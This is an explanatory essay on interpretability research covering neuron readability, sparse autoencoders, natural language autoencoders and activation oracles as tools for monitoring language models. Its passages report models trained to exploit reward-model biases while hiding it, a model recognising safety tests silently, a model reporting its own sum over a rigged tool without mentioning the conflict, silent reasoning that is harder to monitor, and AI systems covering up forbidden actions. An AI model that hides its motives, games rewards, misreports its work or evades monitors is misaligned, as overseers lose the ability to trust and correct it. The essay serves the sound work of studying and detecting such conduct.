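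A Go program can generate an unlimited number of new games by playing against itself. Rogers argues that language has no equivalent. Artificial text can teach a model the form of a summary or an answer, but the facts and the patterns of language have to keep coming from people. Models do well on patterns that are frequent in their data and badly on rare ones. Rogers asks why developers would also have to scale up the data and adjust the mixture to suit the benchmarks if computation alone explained the models' success.

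Rogers is writing about performance, but the point also applies to interpretability. A language model's basic objective is to predict what people write, and people write about diamonds, refusals and Tuesdays, so a model that represents these things will predict better. A general objective can therefore lead a model to learn human concepts, as long as people produced the data. The concepts come from that data, so interpretability researchers don't have to supply them.

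The geometry of activations provides some evidence that helps distinguish what networks learn from the world from what they learn from human writers. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* collects cases in which the activations for related things form a simple shape, such as a loop for the days of the week or the months of the year. The seven-day week is a human convention, so a language model can only have learned it from people. Image models arrange colours on smooth surfaces by hue, saturation and lightness. The source of this arrangement is less obvious, because Huh and colleagues also recovered something close to the human arrangement just by counting which colours appear near each other in photographs.

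The best cases for Wentworth come from biology. According to Goodfire, a model trained on genomes, which people did not write, represents the whole tree of life on a complicated curved surface. The company also reports finding a previously unknown class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease as a clean curve in a model of epigenomes, the chemical marks on DNA. The biomarkers are encouraging in a different way, since people could recognise the concept once they found it, even though it was new to them. Both examples are selected, though. Biologists already knew the tree of life and could look for it, and researchers would probably have missed a structure that matched nothing familiar.

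Systems that learn without human examples may therefore be harder to understand. AlphaZero learned chess by playing itself, and Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) describes how grandmasters had to practise on puzzles to learn some of its concepts. Language models now also train by trial and error on automatically graded tasks such as mathematics and programming. This training rewards any method that works, so it could gradually move a model away from the concepts it learned from human text.

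People can also put concepts into the data deliberately. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) describes language models that the company trained on text annotated with more than 33,000 human concepts. A special module splits each internal representation into three parts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε.

k̂ is the part made of labelled concepts, û is the part made of concepts that the model discovers for itself, and ε is whatever remains. The model's output is a linear function of the sum, so anyone can calculate exactly how much each part contributes to a prediction.

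Guide Labs trained families of these models over a thousandfold range of computation and measured how four properties changed. Larger models detected the labelled concepts more accurately and kept them more separate from the discovered ones. More training text brought the learned concepts closer to the meanings of their human labels. The company fitted each property m with

m(P, D) = e ± (A_P P^−α + A_D D^−β),

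where P is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and e is the value that m approaches with scale. The exponents α and β give the rate of improvement from each source. Simpler fits, based only on total computation, explained between 49 and 75 percent of the variation between models, and the joint fits explained between 62 and 94 percent. An 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as the smaller ones predicted on three of the properties, and better on the fourth.

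These are a company's claims about its own product, and the measures apply to a module that was trained to score well on them. Guide Labs wrote the concepts into the data, so the results are not evidence that networks find human concepts unprompted. They do suggest that a fixed list of human concepts need not hold a model back as it grows, a concern raised by Sutton's history. Someone still has to work out what the discovered concepts in û mean.

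### How readable individual neurons are

If training leads networks to learn human concepts, people might be able to find those concepts in individual neurons without first training an SAE. Cammarata thinks they usually can. In 2023, researchers on a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI judged only about 1.7 percent of a language model's neurons interpretable by their most generous measure. Cammarata now estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model, roughly 90 percent of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

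These figures measure different things, so comparing them directly doesn't show how much progress has been made. In the OpenAI project, GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2 and wrote a short explanation. GPT-4 then used only the explanation to guess how active the neuron would be on each token of other text. The 1.7 percent are the neurons for which the guesses scored above 0.7, meaning the explanation accounted for about half the variation in the neuron's activity. An explanation failed if it was wrong about weak activity or if GPT-4 had described the neuron badly.

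The newer figure comes from preliminary audits of whether a neuron's activations have one main subject. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's output, so a neuron with one function when positive and an unrelated function when negative counts as two clean poles. The result also depends on how weak an activation the auditor includes and on what counts as one subject. For instance, a Titanic neuron's strong activations are about the ship, while its weak ones also cover voyages in general and steam engines. Cammarata says the percentage is a rough guide and considers the question of why things share a neuron more important.

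The proposed reason is "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron comes to detect new things related to those it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy" at all. Anyone who saw only the finished neuron would think its inputs were unrelated. Similarly, Cammarata now thinks the famous neuron that responded to cats and cars detects a V shape common to both, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim* (2026).

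This is a good reply to the charge that networks mix concepts at random, but it implies that the neurons' concepts are only partly human. "Things that grew out of 'iy'" is an intelligible category that no person would have thought of. Cammarata trained versions of the image model InceptionV1 over a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size. The smaller versions had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. If this pattern holds generally, large enough networks will have neurons that ordinary language has no word for.

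Tigges and colleagues ran more demanding tests on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions, and a second model used the descriptions in three ways:

- It predicted whether a neuron would fire on a passage, with 95 percent accuracy against random text.
- It simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. When the researchers switched the neuron off and substituted the simulation, this repaired 73 percent of the damage that was possible to repair.
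- It wrote new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The last result is impressive because a description that only sounded right would be unlikely to produce it. The first is easier to achieve than it looks, since random text rarely mentions what a given neuron detects. One neuron detects text about Colorado, and telling such text from a random passage takes much less precision than telling it from a passage about Utah. The researchers concede that some neurons have unrelated functions. The Colorado neuron, for example, has a rare second function related to tornadoes.

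Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at what neurons do to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" in the output, both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's role is obvious from its effect on the output, but someone who looked only at the inputs would find it incoherent, and an automatic description based on those inputs never mentions "John".

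Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. This does not show that each neuron has a single meaning, since a neuron could contribute unrelated concepts in different cases. But it may be all a researcher needs to follow what a model does on a particular input. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, and that facts were spread over many neurons, but generally over neurons for related concepts.

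| Study | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Whether a description predicts about half the variation in a neuron's activity | True of about 1.7% of neurons |
| Cammarata | Whether one sign of a neuron's output has one main job | Estimated at roughly 90% of poles |
| Tigges and colleagues | Whether a description tells a neuron's passages from random text | 95% accuracy |
| Shone and Dunlap | Whether a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once | About 1% or fewer of sampled cases |

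Neurons also compare well with SAE features as units for tracing circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's neurons give as sparse a set of features as SAEs do. This counts against the idea that researchers must always untangle a network before studying it.

Independent tests of the 90 percent figure are only beginning. inneratom-ai, who showed that larger models need more neurons on each token, announced a labelling study in late November 2026 but had not yet run it. The group's existing results raise one doubt about the Goodfire model, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks. Each subnetwork receives only the tokens routed to it, which can make its neurons look selective. In two other models of this type, sorting the same tokens with a simple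 clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The router in Goodfire's model depends less on what the token is, so this result may not apply there.

### Scale and readability in vision models

Older and more careful evidence points the other way. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested nine image models with psychophysics, the experimental study of perception. They showed people images that strongly activated a unit and images that barely activated it, then asked which of two new images would activate the unit more. Someone who could see what the strongly activating images had in common would usually choose correctly, while someone guessing would be right half the time.

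The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units. People found no model easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was then almost a decade old. Larger models and larger training sets didn't make interpretation easier, and the newest models seemed somewhat harder to interpret.

GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, the network that Cammarata blames for making the field think neurons were tangled. If later architectures fixed the tangle, people should have found their units easier to understand, but they did not. One possible reason is that Cammarata's improved network was adapted from InceptionV1, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues tested models of quite different designs. Cammarata's strongest claim was also about the last layer, while the experiment covered units from many layers. Most importantly, Cammarata had spent months studying neurons, but the participants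 saw only a handful of images for each one, so they would probably have failed on the image equivalent of "iy" and "do it yourself".

Newer work has not overturned the result. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the human participants with an automatic measure that predicted human scores well. This let them test over 70 million units in 835 vision models. Models that classified images more accurately tended to have less interpretable units, and individual models showed the same trade-off during training.

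These experiments measure whether people can spot a visual pattern, a narrower question than whether a network has human concepts. If newer models spread each concept over more units, the units could become harder to interpret while the concepts stayed just as human. The experiments are still the best evidence here on the effect of scale, because the people judging the units had no stake in the answer. They make it hard to believe that bigger networks automatically become easier to interpret, at least in vision.

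### Readable neurons and explained behaviour

Knowing what each neuron responds to is not enough to explain why a model did something, because its behaviour depends on how neurons combine. The largest Gemma 3 model that inneratom-ai tested needs about 286,000 neurons on a single token.

Newsroom America reports that several researchers pressed this point when Cammarata's essay appeared. Potts called it little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of top models' inner workings, and worried that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken the claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons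 matter.

Hilton's percentage and Cammarata's conflict less than they appear to, because a network could have 90 percent readable neurons and still be almost entirely unexplained in Hilton's sense. By the Center's standard, even its 432-parameter network remains unexplained, although researchers know what several of the neurons do.

Plausible labels can also appear where there is nothing to explain. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) named *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of comparisons they made. Méloux and colleagues point out that probes, SAEs and even causal experiments can likewise produce convincing explanations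 of networks with random weights, which have not learned any concepts. Researchers therefore need to show that their explanation beats a specific alternative, such as the one they would get from an untrained network.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, suggests another standard for the Goodfire results: an explanation should predict what a model will do better than simply reading the prompt does. If a neuron for Colorado is active on a question about Denver, that tells an auditor almost nothing new. The critic would like to see tests on unfamiliar patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, on gibberish, on odd tokens that trigger strange behaviour, and on jailbreaks. Safety researchers care most about cases like these, and they are also where concepts learned from ordinary text seem least likely to be enough.

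Neurons have passed some practical tests. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models.

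Shone and Dunlap also studied "unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead, and the neurons helped to show how. This comes much closer to explaining a behaviour, because someone who read only the prompt and the reply could easily conclude that the knowledge was gone. However, the result covers only one kind of behaviour, in models that researchers had deliberately changed and could compare with the originals.

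*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, the working that a model writes out before its answer. This finding is compatible with models using human concepts, because a model can carry out steps in those concepts without writing them down, much as a person does mental arithmetic with ordinary numbers. Conversely, a model can write fluent English while its activations follow some other method.

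The finding matters indirectly. A model that writes out its reasoning has to put its intermediate results into words and work from those words, which pushes it to keep using concepts that words can express. Silent reasoning removes that pressure. Nobody has shown that models' concepts drift away from human ones as a result, and researchers would have to look at the activations to find out.

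## How learned interpreters improve with compute

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are one way to look for reasoning that a model doesn't write out. An NLA turns an activation into text from which a second model can reconstruct the activation. If the bitter lesson applies to interpretability, tools like this should keep improving with more compute.

Learned interpreters improve with compute, but not at everything. An interpreter can reconstruct activations more accurately, help people predict or find something about a model, or help them understand it better, and more training does not always improve all three.

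### From an activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models. Each NLA involves the model under study and two modified copies of it:

1. The *target model* reads some text and computes an activation h at one chosen layer, usually past the middle of the network.
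2. The *verbalizer*, a full copy of the target model, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector. The researchers insert h, suitably scaled, at a placeholder in the prompt. The verbalizer then writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The *reconstructor* is a copy of the target model that stops at the chosen layer. It reads z but never sees h, and a final learned step turns its own activation into a guess ĥ.

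Training tries to reduce the average squared error of the guess,

L = E‖h − ĥ‖²,

where E stands for the average over many activations and over the descriptions that the verbalizer might write for each. The loss does not mention readability or truth. Before this training starts, both copies practise on summaries by another Claude model, which is enough for a rough reconstruction.

The reconstructor learns in the ordinary supervised way. It gets a description, and gradient descent adjusts its weights so that its guess comes closer to h. The verbalizer can't learn like this because its output is words, and there is no way to shift a word by a small amount and see whether the error falls. It learns by reinforcement instead. In the versions built for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each one earns a reward of

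r = −‖h − ĥ‖².

Training then makes the descriptions with above-average rewards more likely. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from its starting point.

In an invented example, activations have only two entries and h is (0.6, 0.8). The verbalizer writes "a short comic poem", and the reconstructor outputs (0.9, 0.4). The squared error is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25, so the reward is −0.25. The verbalizer also writes "a comic poem that needs a rhyme for 'grab it'", and from this the reconstructor outputs (0.5, 0.5). The squared error is 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10, so the reward is −0.10. Training compares each reward with the average, −0.175, and so makes the second description more likely and the first less likely.

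The researchers report the accuracy of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖².

Here h̄ is the average activation. An NLA that always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Suppose the only other activation in the example is (0.8, −0.6), which the NLA rebuilds with an error of 0.20. The average activation is then (0.7, 0.1), and each activation is at a squared distance of 0.50 from it. If the NLA uses the better description of the first activation, L is the mean of the two errors, 0.10 and 0.20, which is 0.15. So FVE = 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7.

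Training on summaries usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, and the growth was roughly linear in the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of training added about the same amount. If going from 1,000 to 2,000 steps added 0.05, the next 0.05 would take 2,000 more steps and the one after that 4,000. The gains are dependable but require increasing amounts of compute, and the curve has to flatten eventually because FVE can't exceed 1.

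### What improves along with reconstruction

Fraser-Taliente's team used five tests to find out whether the descriptions also became more informative. In each test, the team could tell in advance what an activation probably contained, such as a user's occupation. The team also tracked how well the descriptions read and how often they contained false claims about the text.

| Measure | Change during NLA training |
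|---|---|
| FVE | Rose from about 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8 |
| Recovery of known information | Improved on all five tests, sometimes only slightly |
| False claims about the text | Stayed roughly level, at a substantial rate |
| Writing quality | Declined steadily |

On one of the five tests, which asked for simple classifications, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 83 to 86 percent. The information might be missing from the chosen layer, or the test might be too noisy to show a larger improvement. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so they are good for comparing NLAs but don't show that anyone needs one.

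FVE is also a poor guide to which NLA is more useful. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout training than those for two smaller models, Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5, yet it did best on four of the five tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the three target models differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, but their informal experiments with the training reward suggest the same thing. Without the logarithm they had applied to the reward, the descriptions were much better written and more coherent at the same FVE.

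A stricter test is to edit a description and see whether the target model's behaviour changes to match. Opus 4.6 received the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it would normally complete with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ between the two guesses, and added it to the real activation at that one point:

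h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the change. With a large enough α, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". This worked about half the time. Some of the other completions were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edited description contains the word "mouse", so the change might have made the model more likely to say "mouse" anywhere. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt whose formula rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered the model with the difference. The model gave odd numbers much more often than after a random change of the same kind, although the edit had not altered the request for an odd number. This is fairly strong evidence that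 the description captured something the model was using. The behaviour is fragile, though, and does not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

### NLAs in audits

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions showed that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The persistence of this representation made the auditors suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

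This is the most convincing case that NLAs have improved human understanding. People read the descriptions, formed a new hypothesis, and confirmed it from an independent source. The researchers argue that a question-answering tool would have been less useful because nobody would have known to ask it about Russian.

NLAs also detected signs that Opus 4.6 recognised safety tests without saying so. Fraser-Taliente's team took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and counted the response as showing awareness if the NLA's description of any token referred to a test. By this measure, more than 5 percent of responses showed awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. The method flagged only two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were about designing evaluations.

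Nobody can directly observe whether the model believes it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved in the right direction. It rose when they pushed the activations towards test awareness and fell when they pushed them away. It generally fell or stayed the same when they rewrote the tests to look more realistic. The percentages themselves mean little, because sampling more than 50 tokens would probably have flagged more responses. On a test that gives the model an opportunity for blackmail, the NLA even found less awareness than the model expressed openly.

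The auditing game is a better test of usefulness because the right answer is known. Anthropic researchers trained a version of Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models (the models that score answers during training). They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases while hiding this. For example, it might add chocolate to a recipe because, according to the study, reward models score recipes higher if they contain chocolate. An AI agent investigated the model and won if it discovered the reason for these odd habits.

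Without access to the training data, agents won 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 percent without one. The NLA helped the agents connect the habits to a common cause but didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found. When the agents could search only the text that contained the invented study, they usually found it by searching for "reward model", and the NLA didn't help.

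The verbalizer in this test started as a copy of the altered model, so it also had implicit knowledge of the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the training taught it to reveal that knowledge. This may help an auditor, who can start from a copy of any model, but it makes it harder to tell how much of the verbalizer's output came from the activations and how much from knowledge it already had. The choice of layer also mattered, since explanations from NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the general idea that the model was exploiting reward models. More computation at that layer might not have helped.

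Running an NLA takes a lot of compute because it writes about 500 tokens for every token it explains. Explaining every token of a 10,000-token conversation therefore takes around 5 million tokens. The researchers consider NLAs impractical for reading every token of much longer text, and infeasible for reading every token that a model writes in a full-scale reinforcement learning run. Training an NLA takes less compute than one might expect. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the reinforcement learning stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors and raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

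### Sparse autoencoders after the scaling laws

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also improve steadily with compute. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found that SAE training loss fell roughly as a power law in compute, and Leo Gao's team at OpenAI found comparably smooth trends.

Those trends made SAEs look better than they were. Researchers can measure how much an SAE misses by replacing a model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and checking how much worse the model predicts the next token. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs at a single layer usually left a language model only about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. This was hard to see in most papers because they reported the loss on a linear scale. Lowering the loss from 2.0 to 1.5 takes far more computation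 than lowering it from 5.0 to 4.5, so the same rise in loss is much worse when the loss is low.

Gao largely agreed in a reply, and suggested tracking both reconstruction and whether someone can state exactly when each feature will be active. Neel Nanda also accepted the point, but he thought the conversion into computation was hard to do well and said researchers did not know how to evaluate SAEs.

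SAEs gave disappointing results in two sets of practical tests in 2025. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful requests, including kinds that were missing from the training examples. An ordinary probe on the raw activations did very well, while probes that used SAE features were clearly worse on the unfamiliar requests. The team published this negative result in March and cut back its work on SAEs. AxBench, a benchmark from Stanford researchers including Potts, compared methods for steering a model towards a concept and for detecting one. Prompting worked best for steering. For detection, the best method took the difference between average activations with and without the concept. SAEs were not competitive at either task.

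Both tests used concepts that researchers had already chosen, whereas SAEs are supposed to be most useful for finding unexpected ones. The auditing game did require an unexpected discovery, and SAEs did not reliably help there either. The SAE had learned a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting reward models. An SAE can describe an activation only with the features it has learned, and training on ordinary text is unlikely to produce a feature for an idea that rarely appears there.

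Researchers still use SAEs, though more often as one tool among several. In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) introduced turn-averaged SAEs, which are designed to describe a whole turn of a conversation instead of a single token. Because SAEs take less compute than NLAs, researchers can also run them on far more text.

SAEs have also been useful for checking NLAs. In one audit, Opus 4.6 calculated that a sum was 491, then called a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492. It reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had calculated the answer in advance and ignored the tool. The researchers then traced the calculation through SAE features and found one for "ends with 91" that was active before the tool call and influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. This supported the NLA's descriptions and provided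 a causal account that the NLA could not provide by itself.

### Automated descriptions of neurons

Automated descriptions of neurons have improved more consistently, as measured by how well they predict the neurons' activity. In a 2023 OpenAI project, Steven Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons in the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL, then predict their activity from the descriptions. Few descriptions predicted activity well, though more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8.

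Bills and colleagues also found that more capable language models wrote better descriptions, while neurons in larger networks were harder to describe. Extra compute could therefore improve the explainer, but a larger network to explain could cancel out that gain.

A year later Transluce trained smaller models to write and score descriptions. Its system wrote several candidates for each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and kept the one that best predicted the neuron's activity. Writing more candidates is an easy way to turn extra computation into better descriptions, but the improvement is limited by how well the scoring model can tell a good description from a bad one.

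In 2026, Tigges and colleagues used agents to write descriptions good enough to repair most of the damage from switching a neuron off. This test is harder than the one from 2023 because the description has to preserve what the rest of the network uses, not just track the neuron's rises and falls. The studies used different networks and scores, so their results don't show a rate of improvement. testingthewaters also doubts whether the techniques would transfer completely to leading companies' models, whose architectures are secret.

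In all three systems, another language model reads the description and makes the prediction. Automated scoring lets researchers test hundreds of thousands of neurons, but it measures how useful a description is to a language model. A long description full of exceptions might score well and still tell a person little about what the neuron does.

### Activation oracles and the models used to test them

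Karvonen, Bauer and their colleagues found that activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, improve with more and better training data. To test whether NLA training also helps, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took verbalizers from different stages of that training and taught them to answer questions. All of them beat an oracle with no earlier training on activations. But more NLA training did not reliably produce a better oracle, and sometimes the verbalizer previously trained only on summaries did best.

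Training oracles to predict nearby words, as Karvonen and colleagues had done, took fewer resources and often worked about as well. But with two or three million training examples, oracles trained this way sometimes repeated the words before the activation instead of answering the question. More compute had improved their word prediction but made them worse at answering questions. Rewording a question could also raise or lower an oracle's score by 10 percent, which is as large as many of the improvements researchers report.

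The models used to test interpreters are another source of uncertainty. Researchers usually train a model to behave in an unusual way so that they know what an interpreter should find. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) investigates whether the training method affects how easily interpreters find the behavior.

Researchers trained small language models to have one of three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military discussions. For each habit, they used seven training methods and adjusted them so that all the resulting versions showed the habit about equally often. Most were within 6 percentage points of their reference version. The oracle then received the models' activations on prompts unrelated to the habit, and a language model that hadn't been told the habit tried to guess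 it from what the oracle wrote.

The oracle's success varied widely with the training method, although the models behaved much the same. One method mixed the habit into a stage of the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards, which is closer to how unwanted habits would arise in practice. The resulting models were often among the hardest to interpret. Szablewski and colleagues also created 96 models, each by training a fresh network on another model's answers, and the habit was generally much harder to find in these. Steering and two methods that translate activations into likely words gave similarly variable results. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main comparison.

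These models had only about a billion parameters, and oracles for larger models might be more robust. Even so, the result makes many earlier scores hard to interpret. An oracle that finds a secret word in a specially trained model may be detecting a conspicuous trace left by the training. The same may be true in the auditing game, since researchers deliberately gave Haiku 3.5 its hidden motive. If a company spends ten times as much on an oracle and the oracle's score doubles, the company still has to test whether the oracle has also improved at finding habits that nobody planted.

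### Anthropic's change of priorities

Despite these doubts, Anthropic has come to rely more on learned interpreters. For years its interpretability team mainly tried to explain networks completely, by breaking them into parts and working out how the parts interact. The team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

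One reason is the growth of silent reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also has to investigate incidents in which AI systems, including Claude, attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time.

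The other reason is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has proved tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that do this, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

That is a sensible way to use an interpreter whose individual claims are often wrong, because investigators can follow up its leads by checking the training data or running an experiment, as they did with the Russian answers. Relying on it to show that a model is safe would require much more, since its descriptions may leave out a problem.

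### Reconstruction, prediction and human understanding

The clearest gains from compute are in reconstruction, which improved smoothly for both NLAs and SAEs. For SAEs, however, better reconstruction was a poor guide to practical value. NLAs have done better on practical tasks so far, which suggests that free-text descriptions capture something a fixed dictionary misses.

Prediction has improved too, but less evenly. NLAs recover more known information as they train, and automated neuron descriptions now pass harder tests than they did in 2023. But oracles can get worse with more training on the wrong task, and their scores depend heavily on which models researchers test them on.

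There is much less evidence about human understanding. The Russian answers show that people can learn something true and useful from an NLA, but a single success can't show whether more training would have made it easier. None of these studies gave people descriptions from early and late in training and compared what they could work out about the model. Zimmermann and colleagues ran a similar experiment on image models and found no benefit from scale. More NLA training could help or hinder people's understanding, because the later descriptions contain more information but are less well written.

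## Whether training determines what an explanation means

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in the NLA training objective requires a description to be readable, or even to relate in meaning to the activation. NLAs therefore directly test step 3 of the exemption argument, the claim that a general objective does not reliably select human concepts. If the descriptions come out as accurate English, training has selected human concepts without rewarding them. Otherwise, the meaning has to come from something other than training.

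### What keeps the descriptions in English

In early experiments, Fraser-Taliente's team started the verbalizer and the reconstructor as unmodified copies of the target model. The verbalizer had never received an activation in place of a word, and it wrote nonsense. In some runs the text degenerated while FVE, the reconstruction score, went up. The two models were apparently developing a code that no one else could understand.

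The team fixed this with a warm start, a round of supervised training on example explanations. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text that broke off at a random point and listed four or five things that a language model must be "thinking about" there. The last item had to describe the very end of the snippet. The verbalizer then learned to produce Claude's text from the activation, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. Claude never saw the activations, so its lists were guesses based on the snippets. The researchers concede that their prompt "leads the witness" and builds unknown biases into the descriptions.

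During reinforcement learning, with the usual form of the penalty for drifting, the verbalizer maximises

r(h, z) − β log(p(z | h) / p₀(z | h)),

where r is the reward for reconstruction, p(z | h) is the probability that the verbalizer now gives to description z, p₀(z | h) is the probability it gave right after the warm start, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A description that has become a hundred times as likely costs β log 100. The penalty keeps the text close to Claude's English, but it does not check whether the text is true.

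Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that reconstruction alone could never settle what the words mean. Suppose an NLA works well, and someone changes the verbalizer so that it writes "dog" wherever it used to write "cat", and the reverse. Call this swap σ. The reconstructor R changes too, so that it undoes the swap before reading:

R′(σ(z)) = R(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = R(z).

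This relabelling leaves every reconstruction, and therefore the FVE, unchanged. But a person who reads the descriptions would wrongly conclude that the model is representing dogs when it is representing cats. The same is true of any consistent relabelling. Only the warm start and the penalty favour ordinary English over the alternatives.

This does not mean that trained NLAs use a scrambled code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their order and translated them into French, and FVE fell only slightly. Denamganaï tested descriptions of activations from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on a reconstructor from a different family of NLAs. This reconstructor had never trained with the verbalizer that produced the descriptions, yet it recovered the activations as well as the verbalizer's own reconstructor did. For Gemma 3 12B, the verbalizer's own reconstructor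 did better, so some private convention had probably developed there. On the whole, the words seem to keep roughly their English meanings, though the descriptions can still be false.

### An NLA that learned from false descriptions

Denamganaï cites a 2026 experiment that tested how much the warm start matters. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's code and changed little except what Claude wrote for the warm start.

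They first made Claude's text always end with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", a line adapted from the Roman senator Cato. The verbalizer learned to add the sentence every time, but reinforcement learning eliminated it within 100 steps, about an eighth of the run. The sentence wasted space because descriptions were limited to 150 tokens and a sentence that never changes gives the reconstructor no information about the activation.

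Next, they asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves. One passage included the phrase "list-completion momentum, like Carthage's legendary merchant networks". After 100 steps of training, 9 percent of descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps 0.6 percent did. At the end of training, only 2 of 1,000 mentioned it; neither showed any sign of affection for Carthage, and one was about Carthage College.

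These results are encouraging because they show that training can remove an opinion that people put into the warm start but that the activations don't support. The third experiment went much worse. The researchers asked Claude to write false statements related to the snippet. Given an advertisement for a workshop on *arpilleras*, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. Claude still usually quoted the last words of the snippet correctly.

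After training, another Claude model split the descriptions of 1,000 new snippets into separate claims and judged whether each was true of the text. The researchers call the claims that passed "plausible" rather than true, because nobody knows what the model was computing.

| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE when the reconstructor reads Claude's text | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
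| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
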